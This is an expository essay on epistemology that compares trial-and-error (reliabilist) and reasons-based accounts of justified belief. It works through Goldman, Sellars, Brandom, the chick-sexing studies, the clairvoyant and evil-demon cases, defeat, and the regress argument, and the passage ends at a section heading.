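# Trial-and-error learning and reasons as sources of true belief

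## Two accounts of where true beliefs come from

A central question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief, is why some beliefs deserve trust. Many answers are versions of one of two accounts. On the trial-and-error account, beliefs deserve trust because the learner formed them through long testing of the world and correction by failure. On the reasons account, a belief deserves trust only if its holder bases it on reasons that support it.

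Suppose two people both believe that a certain red berry is safe to eat. One is a forager who grew up in the forest where it grows. As a child she tasted almost everything and learned to avoid the plants that made her sick, and over fifteen years her choices improved until she rarely made a mistake. She now picks the red berry without hesitation and leaves a similar, darker one, but she can't explain how she tells them apart. The other is a visitor who has never tasted the berry. He concludes that it is safe because he has found its leaf and flower in a field guide and has watched three families eat the fruit for a week and stay well.

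A belief here is a state of taking something to be true. It does not require words, and the forager shows hers by what she picks. A reason for a belief is something that counts in favour of its being true. The good health of the three families is a reason for the visitor's belief, but his hunger is not, even if it helped to cause the belief.

A justified belief is one that its holder is entitled to hold, whether or not it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who believes that the sky is blue because of a horoscope, which is a true belief without justification. It also describes physicists of the late 1700s, who were justified in believing Newton's physics even though Einstein later corrected it. Knowledge requires more than justified true belief. If a stopped clock happens to show three at three o'clock, a person who trusts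 it has a justified true belief, but one that seems too lucky to count as knowledge.

### The trial-and-error account

Defenders of the trial-and-error account can start from the forager. She knew little at first, but each time she ate something she had some expectation, and when it failed she changed her habits. Accurate expectations lasted, and the others dropped out. It is no accident that most of what she now believes about plants is true, because her beliefs depend on how the plants affected her. She need not have noticed this happening, and the same account can cover an infant or an animal that could never describe it.

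David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that experience works on people in much this way, through custom. A child who has burned a hand on a candle avoids the next candle without needing an argument. Hume also thought that no argument could support the step from past to future, which philosophers call the problem of induction. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was more hopeful and expected investigators who carried inquiry far enough to agree, whatever they believed at the start. In the twentieth century, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach defended learning from experience as a method that will succeed if any method can.

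A good history does not by itself entitle the forager to her belief. Reliabilism links the two by holding that a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, because a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs in the circumstances where people use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the turning point was a 1979 paper by the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman noticed that the processes people ordinarily respect, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false ones. He left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half.

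The idea is older than Goldman's paper. Tang's *Ramsey's Reliabilism* finds it in the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who had read and taken notes on Peirce. In 1926 Ramsey considered a man who always infers that a toadstool is unwholesome from the fact that it is yellow. Ramsey said the man's confidence should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. If nine in ten are, the man should be ninety per cent confident, whether or not he can defend the inference.

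### The reasons account

Defenders of the reasons account can start from the visitor, who can explain why he thinks the berry is safe by citing the guide and the three families, which bear on whether his belief is true. The forager can't give a reason for her belief. She may be right as regularly as a good thermometer, but nobody thinks a thermometer is justified in its readings, so defenders can argue that being regularly right doesn't justify her belief either.

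The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this thought its classic form in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Suppose someone looks at a green object and reports that it is green. For Sellars, the report expresses knowledge only if reports of that kind are good signs of green objects in normal viewing conditions and the speaker knows that they are. To call a state knowledge, he wrote, is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, defends this view and explains it as the requirement that a knower be aware of what entitles her to her claim. The philosopher Robert Brandom, who also builds on Sellars, relaxes the demand for observers and allows that the person able to vouch for their reliability may be someone else.

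More recently, philosophers in the "reasons first" tradition have treated reasons as basic and explained justification in terms of them. Their approach handles defeaters well, where a defeater is new information that removes a belief's justification. Beddor's *Reasons for Reliabilism* uses the stock example of Lori, who believes a wall is red because it looks red. Sal, a trustworthy acquaintance, then tells her that hidden red lights are pointing at the wall. Lori's eyesight is as good as ever, so a reliable process produced her belief, but she no longer seems justified in holding it.

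Reliabilists usually reply that a belief loses its justification when the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to drop it. For Lori, that process is trusting Sal. Beddor responds by adding a third person, Anne, who is also reliable and gives Lori compelling but mistaken evidence that Sal is a compulsive liar. Trusting Sal is still a reliable and available process, so by the reliabilist's test Lori's belief remains unjustified. Intuitively, though, Anne's evidence has restored its justification. The reasons account easily explains this, because Sal's remark was a reason against the belief and Anne's evidence cancels that reason.

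But reliabilists have two advantages, according to Beddor. They can explain why justified beliefs tend to be true, and they can define justification without using related notions such as evidence or rationality. Philosophers who treat "reason" as basic have not yet done either.

### Origin, truth and justification

Arguments about the two accounts often run together three questions:

1. Origin: how did the belief arise?
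2. Truth: why is the belief likely to be true?
3. Justification: is its holder entitled to it?

The two sides can agree that the forager's belief arose from testing and is probably true because testing removed most of her errors. They disagree about whether it is justified. A reliabilist will say that it is, while a follower of Sellars will want her at least to know that she is a good judge of berries.

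The two accounts can reach the same verdict about the visitor for different reasons. Suppose that a printer swapped two pictures in his guide and that the families were eating another species. Many defenders of the reasons account would still call him justified, because his reasons look as good as they did before. A reliabilist would probably agree, because trusting field guides mostly leads to true beliefs. If he were in a country where most field guides are forgeries, the reliabilist would have grounds to withdraw the verdict, but defenders of the reasons account would not, so long as he had no hint of the forgeries.

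The origin of a belief still matters to whether it is justified, as Goldman argued with a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Arthur justifiedly believes some propositions that logically entail a further conclusion. He believes the conclusion too, but only because he hopes it is true, so his belief is unjustified even though he has excellent support for it. Defenders of the reasons account can accept this case, since Arthur has a good reason for his belief but does not base the belief on it.

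A belief can also originate long before its holder is entitled to it. Sellars describes a speaker, Jones, who has a long history of saying "This is green" in front of green things. In the early years these utterances are habits and need not express knowledge. Later Jones can cite the remembered episodes as evidence that he reports green reliably, and from then on his reports can express knowledge. Sellars thus made the learner's history essential to his account. He even held that science is rational because it is "a self-correcting enterprise", a phrase that Peirce's admirers could adopt unchanged. But he denied that a history of successful habits is already knowledge.

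Much of the remaining disagreement is between internalists and externalists. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, or at least lie within her mind, and externalists deny this. If the forager forgot her whole childhood and kept only her habits, an externalist could still count her belief about the berry as justified because those habits are reliable, even though she could not discover their reliability by searching her mind. Many internalists would require something she could find there, like the visitor's memory of the three families. Reliabilists are typically externalists. Philosophers who explain justification through reasons or evidence can be internalists or externalists. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, note that some of these philosophers identify evidence with the believer's mental states, while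 others identify it with facts outside her.

### Reliability and the history behind it

Reliability is a property of a process, and trial and error may explain why a process has it. Suppose a bird hatches with a tendency to avoid striped berries in a region where most striped berries are poisonous. Its way of sorting berries is reliable before it has learned anything. Natural selection may have shaped this tendency, since ancestors that ate striped berries left fewer chicks. That is a kind of trial and error, but no individual bird went through it as a learner.

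A reliabilist can treat the bird and the forager alike. Ramsey did so openly, and Tang points out that he used "habit" for innate instincts as well as acquired rules. Goldman's reliabilism is a historical theory, but the relevant history is the chain of processes that led to a particular belief, which need not include any failures the believer learned from. Evidence that newborns have reliable expectations would therefore not count against reliabilism, but it would limit how much of our true belief an individual's own trials can explain.

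A long history does not guarantee reliability either. If the forager moves to a valley where a poisonous look-alike grows, her fifteen years of practice may mislead her. Tang similarly notes that if most yellow toadstools were unwholesome but people saw only the few wholesome ones, the inference from yellow to unwholesome would hold for most of the species but fail nearly every time anyone made it. The definition of a reliable process therefore refers to the circumstances of its use.

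### Two ways of responding to reasons

"Responding to reasons" can mean adjusting one's beliefs to the evidence or thinking of the evidence as evidence. Melis and Blakey call the first unreflective and the second reflective. In one of their examples, a person remembers tomatoes in the pantry, finds none there, and changes her mind without considering what the empty shelf supports or how strongly. A young child who finds a toy box empty does the same. The empty shelf and the empty box are overriding defeaters, evidence that supports the opposite of the original belief.

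An undermining defeater discredits the source of a belief. For example, a stranger gives you directions to the post office, and then a traffic warden warns you that the stranger is a habitual liar. The warden has given you no information about where the post office is, so the sensible response is to suspend judgement. Melis and Blakey argue that this takes more than adjusting to evidence, because you have to identify the stranger's directions as your evidence and judge them likely to mislead.

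Reflection in this sense differs from slow or careful thinking. When asked what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second, many people have to resist answering "first" before they see that the answer is "second". They can work this out without asking whether their evidence supports the answer.

Sellars's successors tie rational belief to the capacity for reflection, and Melis and Blakey count McDowell, Brandom and Christine Korsgaard among the philosophers who hold this view. They allow that adults form most everyday beliefs without reflection, and require only that the believer be able to consider her reasons afterwards. McDowell gives the example of an animal that flees from danger. The danger is a reason to flee, and the flight makes sense in light of it, but the animal cannot step back and ask whether the danger gives it a reason to run. McDowell thinks that only language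 makes this possible. He is still willing to say that animals know things, in a sense of "know" that does not require the ability to step back.

If unreflective response is enough, the two accounts become similar. The forager's habits are sensitive to differences between berries, and those differences are evidence of which ones are safe. Beddor proposes a combination along these lines, in which a person's reasons are roughly the mental states that feed into her reliable processes. The look of the red berry would then be the forager's reason for believing it safe, even though she could never cite it. A reader persuaded by McDowell will find this notion of a reason too weak, so the combination still depends on whether unreflective response is enough, which is the question it was meant to avoid.

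### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Philosophers test claims about justification with imagined cases, such as a believer who is reliably right but has no reasons. Judgments about these cases can show what our concept of justification requires, but not how any real belief arose. Philosophers also use regress arguments. If every reason needs a further reason, it is hard to see how anyone could begin to justify a belief, and trust in past success seems to need justification too. A sound argument of this kind could rule out an account without anyone observing learners.

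Mathematicians study learning rules, which are procedures that turn the evidence available so far into a belief or prediction. They can prove that a given rule will reach the right answer if the world meets certain conditions, but the proof doesn't establish whether the forager's forest meets them. Simulations show what a rule achieves in an artificial world and how many harmful mistakes it makes there, but not whether any child uses it.

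Studies of newborns help show where abilities come from, because an ability that appears within hours of birth can't depend much on the newborn's own testing of the world. Experiments with infants can then test whether their expectations change when they act on things.

With older children and other animals, researchers can look for the two ways of responding to reasons. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) reports that chimpanzees given conflicting evidence about the location of a reward kept their first belief when the evidence for the alternative was weaker and gave it up when that evidence was stronger. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees weigh evidence reflectively. In *Non-verbal rationality*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested 36 British two-year-olds, along with dogs and pigs, on undermining defeaters. All three groups responded to unreliability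 unselectively, though to different degrees. Experiments like these can show which kind of response a creature is capable of, but not whether the unreflective kind is enough for justification.

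## Imagined cases of reliable belief without reasons

To compare reliabilism with the reasons account, philosophers imagine believers who have either reliability or reasons but not both. A reliable believer who seems entitled to her belief, though she can offer nothing in support of it, is a problem for the reasons account. A reliable believer who seems not to be entitled is a problem for reliabilism, and so is a believer who seems entitled although nearly all her beliefs are false. How serious a problem each case is depends on exactly what reliabilists hold.

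### Goldman's process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out to explain why people count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. He avoided using terms such as "justified", "knows" or "has reason to believe" in the explanation because they belong to the family of notions he wanted to explain.

Goldman began with counterexamples to older proposals. According to one, a belief is justified if its holder cannot doubt it, but a religious fanatic may be unable to doubt his creed. According to another, a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. Against this, Goldman imagined Humperdink, who takes lessons from a quack logician called Elmer Fraud. Fraud teaches him that any "or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink then accepts a forty-part statement because it fits this rule, without noticing that its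 seventh part is "I exist". The whole statement is true whenever someone believes it, since anyone who believes something exists. Humperdink's belief is still unjustified, and Goldman attributed the proposal's failure to its leaving out what caused the belief.

His own theory therefore starts from causes. A process, in his sense, is a general procedure that turns inputs, such as experiences or earlier beliefs, into new beliefs. It has to be general because a single event can't be right 80 per cent of the time. The theory has two main clauses:

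- Base clause: a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs.
- Recursive clause: a belief that results from a process that does take beliefs as inputs is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

A closing clause adds that no other beliefs are justified. A process is conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Goldman needed this notion because even excellent reasoning produces falsehoods from false premises.

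The visitor who decided that the red berry was safe illustrates how the clauses work together. He inferred its safety from his beliefs that three families had eaten the fruit and stayed well. The base clause covers those beliefs because he acquired them by watching. The recursive clause covers his conclusion, provided that inferring safety from a week of good health usually yields true conclusions from true premises. Goldman held that someone who learned a fact from good evidence and has since forgotten the evidence is still justified, even if she cannot defend her belief when asked, so the visitor need not keep remembering the families.

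Goldman noticed a technical weakness in the recursive clause. Suppose someone reasons through ten steps, each of which is right nine times in ten when it starts from a truth. If an error at any step spoils the conclusion, the conclusion will be right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), yet it counts as justified under the theory. Goldman answered that he was describing ordinary people's notion of justification, which they formed without thinking of such chains.

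It is harder to say which process produced a belief. Smith sees a maple outside his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple near his house. The process could be described as vision, vision in good light, or vision of maples on sunny afternoons, and each has its own success rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this "generality problem" may be the most widely discussed objection to reliabilism. In Brandom's version, a man looks at a real barn in a county where most apparent barns are painted fronts. He is a poor judge of barns within the county but a good one within the state, where fakes are rare, and the state could lie in a country full of fakes. Brandom concludes that objective probabilities give no stable answer to whether the man knows he is looking at a barn. Zalabardo (2017) replies in *Inferentialism and knowledge* that this does not undermine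 accounts that define knowledge as tracking the truth and measure tracking by conditional probabilities.

Other reliabilists look at how ordinary people classify the processes that produce beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. People tended to use the same verbs. Their estimates of each process's reliability also correlated with their judgments about whether the character was justified. This is good evidence for Goldman's theory as a description of ordinary judgment, but it leaves open whether the categories people find natural are the ones that best predict which beliefs are true.

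### Experts who cannot explain themselves

Brandom agrees with reliabilists that reliability without reasons is sometimes enough for knowledge. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000) he describes an expert on Central American pottery who has learned over many years to tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by eye. She can't cite any feature that guides her, and she distrusts her first impressions so much that she always runs microscopic and chemical tests before she reports a result. Her colleagues have noticed that these impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks that when the tests confirm an impression, her colleagues can reasonably say she already knew.

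If he is right, a person can know something that she can't justify and would not stake her reputation on. The forager in the earlier example at least trusted her own eye. An internalist can answer that only the colleagues know, because they have the record of this person's successes and she has ignored it. It is also doubtful whether someone who refuses to rely on an impression believes it.

The chicken sexer is a more famous case because he is supposed to be real. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, and skilled workers do this quickly and with very few errors. In the philosophers' story, the workers have no idea how they do it. Brandom repeats a version in which they think they go by sight, but researchers have discovered that they go by smell. They would then be wrong about how they reach their verdicts, as well as having no reasons for them.

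The evidence doesn't support this version. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Carlson spread open each chick's vent and, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb, looked for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. He could circle the region that mattered on a sheet of pictures. By comparing the circled regions, the researchers found that the bead is convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

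They then tested whether a page of instructions could teach the skill. Thirty-six students and faculty members with no experience of it judged the sex shown in 18 pictures, nine of them of males. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and described male beads as round and female ones as pointed or flat. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The others took the test again without the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

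Professionals sex live birds with over 98 per cent accuracy, so a minute of reading does not replace those 24 years. The pictures came from a collection that showed rare and difficult types, and a sexer cannot squeeze the bead in a picture and watch its shape change. The correlation between the novices' accuracy on each picture and the professionals' rose from .21 before the novices read the sheet to .82 afterwards, which is higher than the correlation of .57 between two halves of the professional group. These figures are rough, since they come from 18 pictures and five professionals, but they suggest that the shape of the bead explains much of the professionals' performance.

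The results with photographs also count against the story about smell, because a photograph has no smell and the professionals still did much better than chance. Mississippi State University Extension's *Sexing of day-old chicks* describes the method as visual too. Smell might help in the hatchery, but neither source gives any reason to think it does.

The story is still partly true. In Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, a sexer recalls a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". The professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said that they looked for the bead but also matched "types", and one put the number of types at 45 for each sex. None of them remembered a teacher showing them a simple diagram. They had learned by trial and error, sexing live birds while experts checked the results, and when sexers disagreed about a bird they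 cut it open. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct answer and charged 35 cents for each mistake. The sexers estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best.

So chick sexing does not show that a skill can exist without reasons that can be stated. The roundness of a bead is a reason to think that the chick is male, and sexers could describe it at least roughly. Some learners had it in writing. Canadian Poultry Magazine quotes the first two Canadians to succeed at the work, who had reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy within months and thought a student could hardly classify the formations without the textbook. The philosophers' case now rests only on the expert who, facing a rare type, responds to a feature that she can't describe at that moment. She is a problem for internalists who require an accessible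 reason, but not for philosophers who count facts outside the mind as reasons and accept an unreflective response to them.

### Could a whole community do without reasons?

Although Brandom accepts the case of the pottery expert, he denies that reliabilists can build a general theory of knowledge on it. His argument runs as follows:

1. When the colleagues treat the expert as reliable, they pass from "she is inclined to call this Toltec" to "this is Toltec".
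2. That step is an inference, in which her inclination serves as their reason. To take someone to be reliable is to be prepared to make such inferences.
3. Imagine a community in which everyone is like the expert and nobody ever gives or asks for reasons. Its members respond dependably to pottery, weather and food, but no one treats anyone's response as a reason for anything.
4. Nobody in this community could take anyone else to be reliable. Its members would lack the concept of reliability, and with it the concept of knowledge.
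5. Reliable belief without reasons is therefore possible only as an exception, in a community whose members do give reasons.

The weak point is the move to the conclusion. The first four steps of the argument establish that people need reasons to credit one another with knowledge, but it does not follow that they need reasons to have true beliefs. A community can lack the concept of digestion and still digest its food. Similarly, foragers who never discussed their reasons could avoid poisonous berries for generations, and their beliefs about berries would be mostly true even if none of them could describe another as reliable.

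Brandom has a further premise that would close the gap, which is that a response is a belief only if it plays a role in inference. He argues that a parrot that squawks "red" at red things responds reliably but believes nothing, because for the parrot nothing follows from the squawk and nothing counts against it. If he is right, people who made no inferences would have no beliefs, and so no true ones.

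But inference does not have to be a conversation. A person who finds no tomatoes in the pantry stops believing there are some, even though nobody has asked her for a reason. When a berry makes the forager sick, she stops picking it, stops feeding it to her children and becomes wary of similar berries. Her expectation has consequences for her, and events can count against it, so she differs from the parrot in the way Brandom says matters. Brandom could reply that she merely has more complicated habits than the parrot and still treats nothing as a reason. The dispute would then be about which states count as beliefs, and her expectations about berries would be equally accurate either way.

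The argument is more persuasive about what reasons do for a group. Novices improved at sexing chicks after a minute because somebody had put the relevant difference into words, but the pottery expert can't pass on her skill to anyone. Reasons make it easier to spread true beliefs and to notice when a reliable person has become unreliable.

### A clairvoyant with no evidence of his power

The pottery expert has years of practice, but the American philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a case without any such history. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. One day he suddenly comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour judges that Norman's belief is not justified, even though a reliable process produced it, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

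Keith Lehrer makes the same point without psychic powers in his case of Mr Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of it. The thoughts are accurate, and he accepts them, but he has no idea where they come from and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer thinks Truetemp obviously does not know the temperature. *Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel, 2012) discusses both this kind of case and the psychic kind.

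Goldman shares these intuitions, and in later work he tried to explain them away. He proposed that people carry mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on which ones they have seen succeed. Clairvoyance resembles the bad ways on the list, so people judge Norman unjustified even when the story stipulates that he is reliable. Nagel points out that this explanation works poorly for Truetemp, whose thinking doesn't resemble any familiar bad method. If his thinking matches nothing on the lists, people might be expected to have no opinion about whether he is justified.

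Nagel's own explanation is that the stories are ambiguous. In Lehrer's version, the device makes Truetemp think of a temperature, and he then accepts the thought though it puzzles him. Someone who accepts puzzling thoughts without checking them would also accept false ones, so the process as a whole is unreliable even though these particular beliefs are true. Readers can instead try to imagine that he believes the temperature as automatically as people believe what they see. In that case his belief is reliable, but Nagel thinks readers find it hard to judge such a mind fairly because the story has already put them in a self-conscious frame of mind.

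Other reliabilists concede that reliability isn't sufficient and add a condition. Jack Lyons requires that non-inferential beliefs come from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Eyesight meets this requirement, but Norman's power seems to have appeared without any such development. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) proposes that such believers have a higher-order defeater, which concerns the quality of their own thinking rather than the President or the temperature.

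Lyons's condition brings reliabilism closer to the trial-and-error account, on which Norman's trouble is that he has never tested his hunches. Suppose instead that Norman has had hunches since childhood, has acted on them and has learned to ignore the kinds that failed. He now seems much better placed, but the reasons account also implies this, because he has plenty of evidence that his remaining hunches come true. The case would separate the two accounts only if he forgot all of that evidence but kept the trained habit. He would then be in the forager's position, about which internalists and externalists already disagree, so the case would lose the near agreement that made the original useful.

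### The victim of deception

Stewart Cohen discovered the new evil demon problem as a graduate student at the University of Arizona and first published it with Lehrer in 1983. Graham illustrates it in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* with two characters. Norma walks in a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her exact psychological duplicate, but she is in a vat, where a computer gives her the experiences of someone walking in a park. Everything seems the same to her as to Norma, but nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Because vision is unreliable in Vicki's world, the base clause implies that her beliefs are unjustified. But she handles her experiences exactly as well as Norma does, so internalists conclude that the two are equally justified.

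Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. They grant that she is rational, or that nobody could blame her, but they reserve "justified" for beliefs formed in a way that tends to produce true ones, and hers have no chance of being true. Others agree that she is justified and measure the reliability of her vision outside the vat. Goldman suggested using the actual world, where vision works well. But Cohen also imagined creatures in another world who detect things by "clairvoyance waves", much as we do by light. Their beliefs seem justified although clairvoyance is unreliable in the actual world.

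Ernest Sosa therefore made the standard relative to the speaker's world. Graham objects that the creatures would then be right to call their beliefs justified, while we would be right to deny it. Goldman had also considered counting only environments that no one has manipulated. Graham notes that people might then lose their justification whenever they manipulate their environment by turning on the lights.

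Another option is to judge a faculty by how it works in its normal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Graham's own theory draws on accounts in which a faculty's function depends on its history. If human vision has the function of giving true beliefs because it did so in the past, then Vicki's vision is still the right sort of faculty, but it is working in the wrong place. A drawback is that an exact duplicate of Norma's brain that came together by chance would have no history, so it would have no functions and therefore no justified beliefs. Hanti Lin's internalist reliabilism avoids appealing to the past by judging a method on how well it would do in every situation that the learner's own assumptions leave open.

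Vicki's case also shows a limit of the trial-and-error account. If she has always been in the vat, she has still spent a lifetime predicting, failing and correcting herself. She expects an unripe apple to be sour, and the computer supplies a sour taste. She becomes as skilled as Norma at anticipating her experiences without coming any closer to the truth about where she is. Trial and error produces true beliefs about something only if the failures depend on that thing.

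### Defeat

Goldman already recognized in 1979 that a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief when the believer has been warned against it. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that his memories of being seven are inventions. Jones ignores them and keeps believing his memories. The memories are genuine and his memory is reliable, but he no longer seems justified. Goldman therefore required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief, a condition reliabilists still apply to Lori and her red wall. Jones fails it because he could have used his parents' testimony properly.

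The condition gives the wrong result for Lori once Anne has discredited Sal's warning about the red lights, because trusting Sal is still reliable and available to her. Beddor raises two further problems. In the first, Harry sees a tree and believes that it is there. He also has an unused talent for predicting what the sceptical philosopher Peter Unger would advise, and he admires Unger so much that he would suspend judgment about the tree if he made the prediction. The talent is reliable and available, but simply having it surely doesn't undermine Harry's belief. The second problem, which Richard Fumerton first raised, is circularity. Suppose Lori believed for no good reason that red lights were shining on the wall. She should give up that belief and keep her belief about the wall, which suggests that only justified beliefs can be defeaters. But then reliabilists, who use defeat to define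 justification, would also be using justification to define defeat.

The American philosopher John Pollock had worked out a treatment of defeat within the reasons account. He represented a person's reasons as lines of reasoning, some of which attack others, and gave a procedure for finding which survive. At level 0 every line is "in". At each later level a line is in unless some line that was in at the previous level defeats it. A line is undefeated in the end if it is in at every level from some point on. For Lori the procedure runs as follows:

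| Level | From the wall's look to "it is red" | From Sal's warning to "its look is misleading" | From Anne's remark to "Sal's word is no guide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | in | in |
| 1 | out | out | in |
| 2 and above | in | out | in |

Sal's line defeats Lori's at level 1, but Anne's line also defeats Sal's at that level, so Lori's returns at level 2 and stays in. Without Anne, Sal's line would always be in and Lori's would stay out. Pollock's procedure gives the right result in both cases, but it assumes an answer to the question of which states are reasons for which beliefs.

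### Beddor's synthesis and a difficulty for it

Beddor fills that gap with reliabilism. An experience, or any other state that isn't a belief, is an initial reason for you to believe something if a reliable process available to you is disposed to produce that belief from that state. Something you already have reason to believe is a reason for a further conclusion if a conditionally reliable process would take you from one to the other. The more reliable the process, the stronger the reason. Beddor then uses Pollock's procedure to determine whether the resulting beliefs are justified.

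The look of the wall is thus a reason for Lori because vision is reliable, and Sal's and Anne's remarks are reasons because trusting reliable people is reliable too. Harry's talent for predicting Unger does not undermine his belief that there is a tree, since it would not lead him to believe that there is no tree or that his eyes are misleading him. The circularity also disappears, because the definition of a reason mentions neither justification nor defeat.

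In a harder variant, Harry is good at predicting what Elijah thinks, and Elijah is right about most subjects but thinks that trees don't exist. If Harry would adopt whatever belief Elijah advised, he has a reason to believe that there is no tree. Beddor accepts this but argues that Harry's past experience outweighs this reason, because it supports the belief that what he seems to see is usually there. It is less clear what would protect a young child's belief, since she has had similar experiences but may be unable to conclude anything about her own eyesight from them. How children handle defeaters is a matter for experiment.

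Vicki's case is a more serious difficulty. The computer gives her experiences that feed a process that is unreliable in her world, so by Beddor's definition they are not reasons for her to believe anything. She and Norma would have identical experiences of a tree, but only Norma would have a reason to believe that one was there. Beddor leaves room for this result. He does not take a stand on how finely to divide perceptual processes, and he notes that on one division Lori's experience would not be a genuine reason if she were hallucinating. He also argues that the ordinary notion of a reason is not committed to internalism. That may be true of many cases, but people are persuaded that Vicki is justified because she seems to have excellent reasons. A theory that denies she has them loses much of what made the reasons account attractive. Beddor could measure reliability in some other setting,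 such as the conditions normal for human vision, but he would then face the disputes over which setting to use.

The synthesis also doesn't settle what to think about Norman. Whatever state triggers his clairvoyance is the input to a reliable process, so it could count as a reason that he doesn't know he has. His belief would then be unjustified only if he had a defeater, such as evidence from ordinary experience that sudden convictions about distant people are often wrong. BonJour's stipulation that Norman has no evidence either way seems designed to rule out such a defeater.

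### What verdicts about cases can prove

These verdicts are evidence about a concept, and some are strong evidence. Almost nobody thinks that Humperdink is justified, and Anne's story is an ordinary one in which two acquaintances disagree. Each case is enough to refute a proposed definition. The cases of Norman and Vicki require readers to set aside what they know about hunches and eyesight. If Nagel is right, many readers fail to do this, so their verdicts are about a slightly different story from the one written. Philosophers have considered Vicki's case for forty years and still disagree about whether she is justified.

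Goldman imagined a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. He admitted that neither he nor the people he consulted had clear intuitions about whether wishful beliefs would be justified there. He then supposed that our own world has such a demon, which has been inactive until now but is about to start granting wishes. Wishful thinking would then be reliable in the long run, but people would still call it unjustified. Goldman concluded that we judge whether beliefs are justified according to which processes we believe to be reliable, and that those beliefs about reliability may be wrong.

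If so, people who judge a belief unjustified are mostly expressing what they already think of that way of forming beliefs. Thinking about Norman will not show how often unexplained convictions are true. To find out how often chick sexers are right, Biederman and Shiffrar had to compare their judgments of 18 pictures with the correct answers.

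## Arguments from the regress of reasons

Some arguments about the two accounts start from the fact that people can question any reason, rather than from verdicts about imagined believers. The visitor believes that the red berry is safe because three families ate it and stayed well. He believes that they ate it because he watched them, and he trusts what he saw because his eyes have rarely misled him. Someone could then ask how he knows that.

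The philosopher Peter Klein, in *Infinitism*, traces this line of questioning to the ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who thought it should lead people to suspend judgement. The argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified only if its holder has a reason for it.
2. A reason can justify a belief only if the holder is justified in accepting that reason.
3. Behind any justified belief there must therefore be a chain of reasons. The chain goes on for ever, circles back to a belief it already contains, or stops at a belief with no reason behind it.
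4. Nobody can complete an endless chain. A circle uses a belief to support itself. A belief with no reason behind it is unjustified, by step 1.
5. So no belief is justified.

### Foundationalists, coherentists and infinitists

Foundationalists reject step 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, they hold that some "basic" beliefs are justified, or count as knowledge, without depending on other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately depend on these. The visitor's chain might end with his belief that the woman in front of him is eating a red berry. Aristotle argued that since people know some things by demonstration, they must know others without it.

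Coherentists deny that reasons form a chain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* describes the strongest version, in which a belief is justified if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. The visitor's trust in his eyes, his memory of the families and the entry in his field guide would then support one another. But the beliefs of Vicki, the deceived woman in the vat, cohere as well as anyone's, and nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Coherence may still justify her beliefs, but it doesn't explain why anyone's beliefs are true.

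Infinitists, of whom Klein is the best known, deny that an endless chain of reasons is a failure. Foundationalists assume that reasoning can only pass on existing justification. Klein argues that giving a reason creates a new kind of support, even before anyone has defended the reason itself. On his view, a person never has to finish the chain, only to give enough reasons to answer the questions that the situation raises. Turri's *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism* replies that a foundationalist can strengthen a questioned belief by reasoning just as well as an infinitist can.

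Klein also asks foundationalists whether the feature that makes a belief basic makes it more likely to be true. If the believer says "no" or "I don't know", her belief is open to challenge. If she says "yes", she has given a reason for the belief, and the chain of reasons continues. Klein imagines a "Wednesday foundationalist", who counts any belief formed on a Wednesday as basic. Nobody holds this view, because nobody has any reason to think that beliefs formed on Wednesdays are more likely to be true than those formed on other days.

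### Stopping at a history instead of a reason

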